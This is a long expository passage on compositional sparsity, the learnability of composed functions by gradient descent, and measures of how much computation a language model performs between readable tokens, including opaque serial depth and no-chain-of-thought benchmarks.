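Here βᵢ* is the smoothness of the i-th components, reduced if later functions are rough. The exponent no longer depends on the total number of inputs d, and the hardest small function determines the rate.

With β = 1, the squared error falls as n^(−1/5) for a general function of eight inputs and as n^(−1/2) for the binary tree. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about ten billion examples for the general function and about ten thousand for the tree, ignoring constants and logarithms. The tree's advantage shrinks if a square root, which is infinitely steep at zero, follows one of the two-input functions. That function's effective smoothness then drops to 1/2, the tree's rate slows to n^(−1/3), and the number of examples rises to about a million.

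Schmidt-Hieber also proved a matching lower bound, so no other method can do substantially better across the whole class. The paper shows that wavelets, a classical way of building functions from localised waves, do much worse. Their error still suffers from the curse of dimensionality, even for functions of the form h(x₁ + … + x_d). A single hidden layer can approximate these functions efficiently because they depend on only one weighted sum of the inputs, so the advantage of neural networks over wavelets in this example depends little on depth.

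The result assumes a network in which most weights are zero and which fits the training data almost as well as any such network could. It does not establish whether gradient descent finds one. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, 2025) obtains the same kind of rate without requiring most weights to be zero. The constant in Tang's bound depends on the number of nodes in the graph, which may grow with d. Tang also warns that the assumption that a function has a compositional structure is often hard to justify in empirical economics.

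These bounds are useful only when the network has fewer active weights than there are examples, but many modern networks have far more. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits the size of the weights instead of their number. It takes the square root of the sum of squared weights in each layer (with a small adjustment for constants), multiplies the results across layers and caps the product. The network can then be any width, and for a binary tree the exponent depends on d only through the logarithm of d.

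But the guaranteed convergence rate is very slow. For the eight-input tree with β = 1, Huang and colleagues' formula gives n^(−1/20), so a squared error of 0.01 would take 10^40 examples instead of ten thousand. Methods that ignore the tree achieve a faster rate of n^(−1/5), and the new bound becomes better than that only somewhere between 64 and 128 inputs. Huang and colleagues say that nobody knows whether their rates are sharp. The theorem shows that very large networks can also escape the curse of dimensionality, but it can't explain how quickly they learn in practice.

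### Every efficient program unrolls into a sparse graph

Poggio and Fraser (2024) stated in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions* that every function a computer can evaluate efficiently is compositionally sparse, and so has a suitable graph. "Efficiently" means that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, finishes in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input. Danhofer and colleagues supplied a proof, and Poggio (2025) gives a similar one in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*.

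A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a short list of rules. The rules determine what the head writes, which way it moves and which of a few internal states comes next. We can record a run as a grid whose rows, from top to bottom, contain the whole tape after each step, with the head's position and the machine's state marked in each row. The head moves at most one cell per step, so the content of each cell depends only on that cell and its two neighbours in the row above, which makes it a node with three inputs. A machine that runs for T steps can use at most about T cells, so the grid has around T² nodes, and the last row contains the answer.

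A more careful construction needs only about T·log T gates. A tree of two-input gates can replace a gate with many inputs. For example, eleven two-input ANDs arranged in four levels compute the same function as one twelve-input AND.

Turning the circuit into a neural network is easy because any circuit can be built from AND and NOT. For bits x and y, ReLU(x + y − 1) computes x AND y, and 1 − x computes NOT x. Poggio handles real numbers by fixing a precision and writing each input in binary, with a separate circuit for each precision. The network therefore receives bits, which can change how much depth a task needs, as it did for repeated tent maps.

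### Enough depth is not required depth

All efficiently computable functions are compositionally sparse, so this property cannot be used to identify the ones that need depth. Addition is compositionally sparse, and so is the function computed by any ordinary trained network, whether it has one hidden layer or a hundred, because running the network is itself an efficient computation. Knowing that a model's function is compositionally sparse therefore doesn't help determine whether a shallower model would suffice.

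Poggio nevertheless calls depth "a mathematical necessity" for representing these functions efficiently. The depth separations cited in support prove this only for particular functions, and addition is a counterexample to the general claim. The depth of an unrolled graph depends mostly on the program being unrolled. A program that finds parity by reading n bits one at a time gives a graph at least n steps deep, while the XOR tree has a depth of about log₂ n.

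The graph can also be enormous. If a program takes a million bits of input and runs for a trillion steps (the square of the input length), T·log₂ T is about 40 trillion gates. The estimate of d·ε^(−2) parameters applies only when the graph has about d nodes, each reasonably smooth. For a single function with a fixed number of inputs, the word "polynomially" in the definition sets no limit. Even the table of 32,768 ANDs for the parity of sixteen bits would satisfy the definition if its larger gates were replaced with two-input gates.

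The theory gives a strong guarantee for functions with small, smooth graphs and a much weaker one for everything a computer can do efficiently. Nobody has proved that tasks such as recognising objects or writing software belong to the first group. Poggio and colleagues discuss two reasons why many might. One is that physical processes tend to be local at each scale, so questions about the world break up into local steps. They find this unconvincing because simple local rules can simulate any computation, with no guarantee of efficiency. They conjecture instead that the brain's wiring favours local steps, and that this shapes language and the problems people care about. If so, the small graphs for human tasks might well resemble the way people describe those tasks. That would help interpretability, but it is a conjecture that rests on another, and it gives no reason to expect the same of tasks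 beyond human ability.

### One function, many sets of features

Even a small graph doesn't determine which features a network will hold. Multiplication can go in any order, so 135,135 different binary trees compute the product of eight numbers. Each tree computes six of the 246 possible partial products before the final result. One network might compute x₁x₂ and another x₁x₅, with identical outputs on every input. If the numbers are positive, a third network could add their logarithms in one step and convert back, without computing any partial product.

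Many functions allow less freedom than products do. A tree for (x₁ + x₂)(x₃ + x₄) cannot begin by combining x₁ and x₃ into a single number, because their relative effect on the output depends on x₂ and x₄. But a network could multiply out the brackets and compute x₁x₃, x₁x₄, x₂x₃ and x₂x₄ instead. Even a network that combines x₁ and x₂ first could store the cube of their sum rather than the sum itself, as long as the next step undoes the cube.

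Schmidt-Hieber wants only to estimate the function, so this ambiguity "causes no problems", and the analysis can use whichever decomposition gives the fastest rate. But the ambiguity matters a lot for understanding what happens inside a network. Danhofer and colleagues list as an open question which decomposition a network learns, and whether its architecture, its training or the data determines this. To establish that a task requires certain composed features, an argument would have to show that every efficient graph for the task contains them, or that training reliably favours the graphs that do, and the universality theorem shows neither.

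The theorem also doesn't give the nodes any meaning. Poggio and colleagues originally used "compositional" in the sense it has in language and vision, where words make up sentences and parts make up objects. They point out that this is narrower than the mathematical sense, which covers any function of a function. The universality proof shows only that functions are compositional in the mathematical sense. A typical node in an unrolled program holds something like "the symbol in cell 512 after step 40,000". That description is exact, but a reader learns nothing about the input from it.

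A function composed of simple parts can still be opaque. In a sparse Boolean circuit, every node is easy to describe in terms of the nodes just before it, because a gate with three inputs needs a table of only eight rows. The same node may also be easy to describe in terms of the original inputs, as in the XOR tree, or it may require an enormously long formula. Sparsity guarantees a short description only in terms of the preceding nodes, so a person could check every gate and still not know what any of the later ones detect.

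## Which composed functions training can find

Training usually uses gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly calculates the gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each weight would alter the average error on a batch of examples. Each step moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. If the gradient contains almost no information about the target function, the weights change without moving toward a solution, even if a compact one exists.

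### The parity of a hidden subset

The standard example is learning a hidden parity. Each input is a random string of n bits, and its label is the parity of a fixed subset of k bits. The examples don't mark which bits are in the subset. With n = 50 and k = 10, there are about 10 billion possible subsets. Fifty examples almost always rule out all but the correct one, because each wrong subset has a 50% chance of giving the wrong label on each example. With a few more examples, Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the subset quickly. A small network can also compute the parity, since the earlier construction for sixteen bits needs only ten ReLUs here.

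Gradient descent struggles to learn a parity because a partly correct guess predicts the label no better than a completely wrong one. A guess with nine of the ten bits right is correct exactly half the time, the same as a guess with all ten wrong. According to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), any method that learns from noisy averages over examples, as gradient descent does, needs a number of steps that grows as n to a power proportional to k. This holds for every architecture, so extra layers don't help.

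Training can still solve small cases. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on strings of up to 30 bits, of which up to four were relevant. At a suitable learning rate, nearly every kind found the relevant bits within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. The error typically stayed near chance for a long time and then fell suddenly. None of a million runs succeeded unusually early, so the networks were not finding the bits by lucky guessing. The gradient was slightly different on the relevant bits from the start, and training gradually amplified the difference.

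That faint signal shrinks fast as k grows. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, show that the gradient depends on the correlation between the parity and whether a neuron is active. For a neuron with random weights, their bound implies that the typical correlation is below 0.00001 for a parity of 100 bits and below 10^(−21) for 400 bits. *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning*, a 2020 paper, notes that a machine with limited precision rounds such gradients to zero, so gradient descent gets stuck.

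Shoshani and Shamir prove that noisy gradient descent on a ReLU network with one hidden layer needs a number of steps exponential in k to learn a parity of k bits, even when the parity covers every input bit and there is no subset to search for. The proof assumes ordinary random starting weights and a simplified measure of error. A specially built network can learn any parity by simulating Gaussian elimination, so the difficulty applies to standard networks rather than to all networks.

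### Coarse and fine detail

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, studied tasks that, unlike parity, need depth even with ReLUs. They used fractals, which repeat the same structure at smaller and smaller scales. Their simplest example is the Cantor set, built by removing the middle third of the line from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for n levels. The task is to decide whether a point lies in a remaining piece (positive) or in a gap (negative).

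A deep network can fold the two halves of the set onto each other at each level, much as the tent map does. This takes 2n hidden layers of ten units each. A network with one hidden layer needs about 2^n units, because it has to separate all 2^n remaining pieces.

Whether training finds the deep solution depends on where the negative examples lie. Suppose there are five levels and half of the examples are positive. If the negative examples are spread evenly across the levels, a rule that recognises only the largest gap is right 60% of the time, and each further level adds ten percentage points. If all the negative examples lie in the smallest gaps, a rule that recognises the first four levels is right only 50% of the time.

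Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that training fails in the second case if the set has enough levels. A network with random weights bends at relatively few points. The pieces left just before the last removal are so short that the bends almost certainly miss them, so the network's output is a straight line on each piece. Each piece has negative points in a gap in the middle and positive points on both sides, so the two groups have the same average position. A straight line can't separate them, and their contributions to the gradient cancel to zero.

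For example, a network with 100 hidden layers of ten units each can classify a fifty-level Cantor set perfectly, but by this theorem at least 99% of random starting points have a gradient of zero. The smallest gaps in that set are about 10^(−24) wide, so no real dataset resembles it.

The evidence that training succeeds in the first case comes from experiments. On a two-dimensional Cantor set with five levels and evenly distributed negative examples, wide enough networks of depth five reached almost zero error, and deeper networks used their parameters more efficiently than shallower ones. Accuracy dropped sharply as the negative examples moved to finer levels. But on the Sierpinski triangle, another fractal, the location of the negative examples made no apparent difference to wide networks.

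Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjecture that if no shallow network can do much better than chance on a task, gradient training fails on it at every depth. They observe that on real tasks, shallower networks often perform well, though not as well as deep ones. If the conjecture is right, networks can't be trained from examples alone to compute the functions behind the most dramatic depth separations, including Telgarsky's sawtooth. Training can also fail on functions that shallow networks can compute, such as a hidden parity, which a small shallow network can compute exactly.

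### Staircases and leaps

Adding terms to a function can make it much easier to learn. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, write each bit as 1 or −1, so that a parity is a product. Compare

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

with x₁x₂x₃ alone, where the three variables sit at unknown positions among d inputs.

The term x₁ makes the longer function correlate with a single variable, so the gradient singles out x₁ immediately. Multiplying the function by x₁ gives 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, because x₁² = 1. Since x₂ is now a separate term, a neuron that already responds to x₁ gets a clear signal about x₂. Multiplying by x₁x₂ isolates x₃ in the same way. A function whose variables can be found one after another like this has the staircase property. The product x₁x₂x₃ lacks this property. Multiplying it by x₁ leaves x₂x₃, which doesn't correlate with either variable, so the network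 has to find all three variables together.

Abbe and colleagues measure this difficulty by a function's leap. Arrange the terms in the order that keeps the number of new variables per term as low as possible. The leap is the largest number of new variables that any term then adds. Their rule is that training takes about d^(leap − 1) steps, or d steps if the leap is 1, with a fresh example at each step. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

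| Function | Leap | Training steps | Steps for 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | d | 1,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | d² | 1,000,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | d³ | 1,000,000,000 |

The computation per step also grows with d, so the total for the first two functions is about d² and d³. In one simulation with 100 inputs, the target had four terms, covering the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables. The error fell in stages, staying flat for long stretches while the network searched for the next group of variables.

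The general rule is a conjecture, but Abbe and colleagues proved a version of it for certain functions of Gaussian inputs, using a network with one hidden layer and a modified training procedure. The simulation also used one hidden layer. Such a network learns variables in order of difficulty but never computes one hidden feature from another, so learning in stages is not evidence of composed features.

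### A random grammar

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini et al., 2023) introduces a family of tasks in which networks build features from other features. Its random hierarchy model generates data from the top down, like a grammar. It starts with one of n_c class labels and uses one of that label's m rules to replace it with a string of s high-level symbols. It then uses one of each symbol's m rules to replace that symbol with s lower-level symbols, and so on. After L levels, the resulting s^L symbols form the input, from which the network has to recover the label.

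Each level has its own vocabulary of v symbols. The rules are random, except that no string can come from two different symbols. The m strings that can replace the same symbol are called synonyms, because swapping one for another never changes the label.

Suppose n_c, m and v are all 8, with s = 2 and L = 3. A label becomes two symbols, then four, then eight, and the model can generate 8⁸ = 16,777,216 different inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks need about

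n_c · m^L

training examples, which is 8 × 8³ = 4,096 here, or one in every 4,096 possible inputs. A fourth level would multiply the required examples by eight, to 32,768, while squaring the number of possible inputs. Networks with one hidden layer, which they tested on two-level tasks, needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs.

The formula follows from counting. Because the rules are random, some pairs of input symbols are more common in some classes than in others. Here, the differences are about 35% of the average frequency. With 4,096 examples, each of the 64 possible pairs appears at a given position about eight times per class. Random variation in a count of eight is about √8, or 35% of the count, so the real differences become detectable at roughly this number of examples. Synonyms have identical class frequencies, so a network that learns these frequencies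 can group synonyms together. It can then treat each group as one symbol and repeat the process a level higher.

To check whether trained networks do this, Cagnetta and colleagues swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much each layer's activations changed. With enough data, the second layer became almost insensitive to swaps at the lowest level, the third layer to swaps one level up, and so on. This insensitivity appeared at about the same number of training examples as the networks needed to learn the task. The networks had therefore learned composed features that correspond to the grammar's hidden symbols, even though the training data contained only inputs and labels.

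They also built a version in which no pair of symbols is more common in one class than in another, at any level. Deep networks failed to learn this version. Their error stayed close to that of random guessing even when they trained on more than 90% of all possible inputs, particularly with more than two symbols per level. With two symbols per level, this version is the parity problem. Both versions have the same tree of small functions and are equally sparse in the compositional sense, so sparsity can't explain why the original is learnable.

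The formula is less informative about real data. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that learning CIFAR-10 should take between 1,000 and 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But the estimate assumes three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms per feature, and nobody has measured these numbers for photographs.

### Proofs, and why the signals fade

*Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Wang, Nichani and Lee, 2023) proves that training can exploit one level of composition. The target applies a polynomial of degree q to the output of another polynomial, which has degree k and takes d Gaussian inputs. For a large class of inner polynomials, a network with two hidden layers, trained one layer at a time, learns the target from about d^k examples. Once it has learned the inner polynomial, it only has to learn a function of one variable.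 Kernel methods, which use fixed features, need about d^(kq) examples. With d = 100, k = 2 and q = 3, the network needs about ten thousand examples and kernel methods need about a trillion, ignoring constants. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) proves a similar result for a broader class of hierarchical targets, where gradient descent turns one high-dimensional problem into a sequence of lower-dimensional ones.

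*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) extends such guarantees to many levels. It proves that a convolutional network with L layers can learn an L-level random hierarchy model from roughly m^L examples, which confirms the formula for deep networks up to smaller factors. The network's architecture matches the tree, and each layer in turn learns to predict the final label from a single group of symbols. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially more examples is still a conjecture.

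Ren and colleagues describe three conditions as sufficient, but not necessary, for this kind of training to work: the lower-level features correlate with the label, each layer can fit this signal without also fitting noise from the levels above, and the next layer can reuse what it learns. Barak and colleagues found a case in which training one layer at a time is impossible but training all layers together works.

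Correlations with the label tend to weaken as a hierarchy gets deeper. Li and Mossel (2025) proved this in *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions* for trees of functions with independent inputs. The functions don't have to be specially chosen. If each is at least slightly non-linear in a suitable sense, the correlation between the tree's output and any fixed low-degree polynomial of the inputs shrinks exponentially with depth.

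The signal from individual inputs fades as majority votes are composed. In a tree of three-way majority votes, the first level takes the majority of each group of three inputs, and each later level does the same with the results of the level before. A ten-level tree has 59,049 inputs. Each has a correlation of 1/1,024 with the output, and a weighted sum of all of them can explain only (3/4)^10, or 5.6%, of the output's variation. In a tree of XOR gates, single inputs explain none of the variation even after one level.

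A balanced tree over a million inputs has only about twenty levels, so even with exponential decay in depth, the number of examples needed grows only as a power of the number of inputs. This can still be far too many. For a twenty-level random hierarchy with the parameters above, the formula gives about 9 × 10^18 examples. Li and Mossel's theorem also doesn't directly apply to images or text, because real inputs are not independent.

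### Predicting the next symbol

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, without class labels. In the random hierarchy model, correlations between symbols can replace correlations with a label. According to *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025), a network trained to predict the last symbol of a string improves in steps. With s = 2, it first learns the rules that link the last symbol to its neighbour, then those for the last four symbols, then those for the last eight. Each step needs more data than the last, because the correlations that reveal higher-level symbols are weaker.

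*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) studies transformers in this setting too, training one with five blocks on 268 million sentences of 32 symbols each. Because the grammar is known, researchers can calculate exactly the best possible prediction at each position, and they know which hidden symbols produced each sentence. They have neither kind of information for ordinary text.

### Whether a partial signal gives a feature a name

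These results suggest that when a network learns a hierarchy only from inputs and final answers, each of its intermediate features will usually predict the answer a little. Researchers trying to interpret the network can therefore look for groups of inputs that predict the answer in the same way and test whether the network treats them alike, as the synonym experiment did.

A feature that predicts the answer need not mean something people would recognise. Ren and colleagues prove that each layer of their network learns the probability of each class given the symbols it receives. Synonyms produce the same probabilities, so these can stand in for the hidden symbol they share. A researcher could read them as "class 3 is slightly more likely than usual", but this doesn't explain what the inputs have in common.

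In the random grammar, the rules may be all there is to explain. With the parameters above, a symbol one level above the input stands for any of 8 pairs, a symbol two levels up for any of 512 strings of four symbols, and a label for any of 2,097,152 strings of eight. Defining each symbol through the ones below it is far shorter than listing these strings, since 192 rules cover the whole task. These composed features have a short formal description, but people have no concepts for them because the rules are random. Features of real data may well be easier to name, but that would depend on the data rather than on the partial signals.

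### Supplying the intermediate steps

Training can find functions without partial signals if the data includes intermediate results. In the earlier example of ten hidden bits among fifty, the data could include the parity of the first relevant bit, of the first two, and so on up to all ten. Each label combines the previous one with a single new bit, which the learner can find by testing at most fifty candidates one at a time. Ten rounds therefore take at most 500 checks, compared with 10 billion possible subsets.

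*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves that easier examples can have a similar effect. The task is a chain of k double lookups, each using one table that the model must have memorised and one that the input provides. In the paper's illustration, the prompt gives the facts that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and the model must answer which day John plays. To do this, it must have memorised that quarterbacks play football.

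A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can perform the whole chain, so eight double lookups take four layers. But if the training data contains only full-length chains, any method that learns from noisy averages needs time or data exponential in k. As with parity, almost-right solutions score little better than wrong ones. If a random guess replaces one of the eight memorised tables, expected accuracy falls to chance, even if the other seven are right.

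Training takes polynomial compute if the data also includes chains of length 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k. The model memorises the tables from the shortest chains, and each later layer learns to join two shorter chains. This works whether the model sees the examples in order of difficulty or all mixed together. Ordinary text also mixes easy and hard questions, so language models may learn some compositions that they could not learn from the hard questions alone.

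*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) proves the most general result of this kind. In its setting, each example has many labels. Some are simple functions of the input, and the rest are simple functions of simpler labels. A residual network, in which each layer adds its output to a running total, can learn all the labels efficiently even if the training data doesn't specify which labels depend on which. For any polynomial-size circuit, Daniely can construct labels that make it learnable, even if the circuit needs far more depth than earlier guarantees allowed. One example is a cryptographic function that would probably be impossible to learn from its inputs and outputs alone. The theorem assumes that every example lists all the labels that apply to it, and Daniely notes that real datasets usually give only one.

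Training on intermediate results therefore weakens the link between what a network can learn and what predicts the final answer. This training also affects how easily people can name the features. In Daniely's informal example, a person labels the wheels and windows in a picture of a car, and the network learns features that already have names. But in the formal model, each label the teacher gives is a majority vote over randomly chosen neurons in the teacher's brain. Such labels make a complicated function learnable, but they need not match any concept the teacher could put into words.

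## How much a language model can compute before it writes anything down

A language model can write intermediate results in its chain of thought and use them later, so a long calculation doesn't have to fit into one pass through its layers. The amount of composition that has to happen inside the network therefore depends on how much a single pass can compute.

### One pass is a shallow circuit

In each transformer layer, attention compares a token's position with earlier ones and takes a weighted average of their vectors, and a small feedforward network then transforms the result. The average has as many terms as there are tokens, but a threshold circuit can add up a long list of numbers, and do the multiplications, divisions and exponentials that attention needs, in a fixed number of layers. So it can compute each transformer layer in a fixed number of its own layers, however long the prompt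 is.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a threshold circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can reproduce any transformer with a fixed number of layers. Their proof assumes that the precision of the transformer's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the prompt's length. The theorem limits how long a chain of dependent steps can be, but not how much a transformer can do in parallel, since such circuits can multiply and sort long lists of numbers.

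For example, suppose a model is given a list of a thousand successive rearrangements of five cups and must work out where each cup ends up. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that this task is as hard as anything that circuits of two-input gates can do in logarithmic depth. Theorists widely conjecture that threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size cannot do everything those circuits can. If so, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the cups through arbitrarily long lists in one pass.

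A little extra depth solves this problem. Any two consecutive rearrangements are equivalent to a single one, so merging them in pairs reduces a thousand rearrangements to one in ten rounds, and two thousand in eleven. In 2025 Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length can solve every problem that can be solved with a fixed amount of memory in one scan of the input, including the cups problem. These transformers can also determine whether a route connects two points in a network, by finding which points are within one link of each other, then two, then four. In the earlier example, a transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers used the same doubling to perform a chain of k double lookups.

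Evaluating a circuit seems to be inherently serial. The task is to find a circuit's output, given a description of the circuit and its input bits. Every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time can be rewritten in this form, because any efficient program can be unrolled into a circuit. P ≠ NC is the conjecture that some of these problems need many successive steps, meaning that no polynomial-size circuits solve them with depth bounded by a power of the logarithm of the input length. If it is true, a language model can't evaluate every circuit in one pass with a fixed number of layers, or even with a number that grows with the logarithm of the input length.

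The difficulty of the planning problem that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite depends on the same conjecture. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning is this hard when actions have uncertain results, but they also showed that it is easy to do in parallel when each action has only one possible result. Two tasks that a person would call planning can therefore differ greatly in how many successive steps they need.

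Chain of thought removes the limit. During a pass, each position can use what earlier positions computed, but only in lower layers. A result in the top layer can get back to the first layer only as a written token. To evaluate a circuit, the model can write down the value of each gate in order. For each gate, it looks up two earlier values and applies the gate, which takes a fixed number of layers. A logarithmic number of written tokens adds little, but Merrill and Sabharwal proved that with a polynomial number, and minor changes to the standard design, transformers can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

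These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't establish whether a particular model can manage ten dependent steps or a thousand in one pass.

### Counting the steps between readable points

Google DeepMind's opaque serial depth measures the limit on how much a model can compute before it writes anything down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the model's computation across all passes as one large circuit. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function such as ReLU to one number. The researchers then mark the points that people can read, which are normally the tokens of the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer. Each marked point is a function of the marked points before it, and the depth of that function is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes it. The opaque serial depth is the largest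 of these depths.

The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters. Without this restriction, a giant lookup table could replace almost any long calculation. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the steps in the network as it is built, which gives an upper bound on that circuit's depth.

Their small network has one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons each, and one output. Its depth is 9, where adding four numbers counts as two steps.

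| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add | Apply ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

They also calculated the bound on depth for Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight models. For the one-billion-parameter model, the bound is 4,370 + 8·log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. At its maximum input length of 32,768 tokens, this is 4,370 + 8·15 = 4,490. For the 27-billion-parameter model, which accepts up to 131,072 tokens, the bound at maximum length is 11,322 + 20·17 = 11,662. The larger model has about 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Input length accounts for less than 3% of either bound.

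A model can also gain parameters without gaining depth, so it can store far more facts without being able to perform longer chains of steps. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, uses only some of its parameters for each token. An automated version of the calculation gave a bound of 4,096 for one such model, which uses 11 billion of its 91 billion parameters at a time. The same tool gave 11,268 for the Gemma model with 12 billion parameters. The comparison is rough because the mixture-of-experts calculation assumed an input of only 512 tokens.

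A single addition counts as a step, so a depth of 4,490 doesn't mean a model can make 4,490 successive inferences. The true depth may also be much lower than the bound.

The measure is called "opaque" because it treats all computation between the marked points as opaque. Even the transparent XOR tree for sixteen bits counts as four steps of opaque computation. The measure limits how much composition can happen between those points, but not how hard the composed features would be to understand if researchers looked at them. Readable text is not a full explanation either, because a token captures only one point in the calculation that produced it.

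### Sending hidden states back to the start

Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user decide which points are readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, propose a fixed rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). A point counts as a readable bottleneck if the model learned to produce the outputs at that point by imitating human-understandable material such as text or code. Developers must also not have added outputs that lack such a meaning, or changed the model to treat the tokens as another type of data. Sheffield and colleagues call the resulting measure NLS depth, after the "natural-language-rooted" points that separate one stretch of hidden computation from the next.

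For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and an input of S tokens, NLS depth is roughly

L · (4·log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. With 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and 131,072 tokens, this comes to 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the number of layers doubles the result, whereas doubling the length of the vectors adds less than 5%. These figures aren't comparable with the Gemma bounds, because Sheffield and colleagues let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers and set a fixed limit of 10²⁶ gates.

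The rule classifies tokens by where they come from, so chain-of-thought tokens count as readable even if further training makes them hard to follow. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because it lets a developer calculate the depth before training a model. Among open-weight models with a text chain of thought, they found none with an NLS depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Developers have instead added successive steps by having models write more.

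Other designs add depth without writing text. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, so looping a block of 60 layers twice gives the depth of a 120-layer model without adding parameters. COCONUT, a design from Meta, feeds the model's final hidden vector back into the first layer in place of a token, so a thousand steps have a thousand times the depth of one pass.

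The hidden vector also carries much more information than a token. The mixture-of-experts model above has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so a token holds about 17 bits. Its hidden vector has 2,048 numbers, so if each number uses 16 bits, the vector holds 32,768 bits.

Some recurrent designs are shallower than COCONUT. In an ordinary recurrent network, a path can go up through the layers or across to the next token, but never back down. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the network's depth therefore grows with the sum of the layers and tokens, while COCONUT's grows with their product. With 60 layers and 1,000 tokens, the ordinary network is about 1,060 layer-sized steps deep and COCONUT is about 60,000. Depth grows even less in Mamba, another recurrent design, because its updates can be merged in a few rounds, like the rearrangements of the cups. An equivalent parallel circuit is therefore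 only moderately deeper than a transformer.

*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a design that carries hidden state from every token to the next. If the recurrent part has 20 blocks, a path through 1,000 tokens passes through 20,000 blocks, although each token still requires running only 20. Zhang has not yet shown that this improves reasoning. If such designs become competitive, the theoretical reason to expect long calculations to appear as text will no longer hold.

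### Answers without written steps

Tests without chain of thought show how much of the available depth models use. Multi-hop questions are useful for this because each lookup depends on the previous result. "What element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" has two hops. On a set of questions like this, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9%. Every model was at or near chance on four hops.

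Shortcuts probably explain few of these answers. The questions combine unrelated facts, and always guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time. But users can't switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so the test used a workaround and counted any response that returned reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported and inflated the scores.

Gemini 3 Pro reached these scores with a meaningless count of 300 numbers after each question. Without the count, it scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions. The extra tokens give the model more positions to work on in parallel, but they don't lengthen the longest path through the network, because every path still goes through the layers only once. More parallel computation therefore nearly doubled the score on three-hop questions, even though those questions seem to need more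 sequential steps.

Claude Opus 4.5's results on a simpler version also suggest that the number of steps isn't the main obstacle. When the prompt contained tables of all the facts needed and repeated both the tables and the question, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. A single pass can therefore fit at least four dependent lookups. Recalling memorised facts in the right order seems to be harder, possibly because the model stores some facts in early layers, which have already run by the time a later layer works out which fact is needed.

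*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and co-authors) covers a wider range of tasks. It tests 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks that include mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and tool use. It estimates how long each question takes a person, then fits a curve to each model's success rate against that time. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5.5 without chain of thought, this is about three minutes.

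This horizon has doubled about every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. An earlier study found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks with chain of thought. The two trends diverged after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute this to written reasoning, which has produced most of the gains since then.

Time horizons measure how hard a task is for people, which isn't the same as how many dependent steps it needs. A person may spend three minutes on arithmetic that a network does in parallel, or on remembering a fact. Some of the human times are estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 rather than measurements. Because models had to answer in unfamiliar ways during the tests, better prompting might produce longer horizons.

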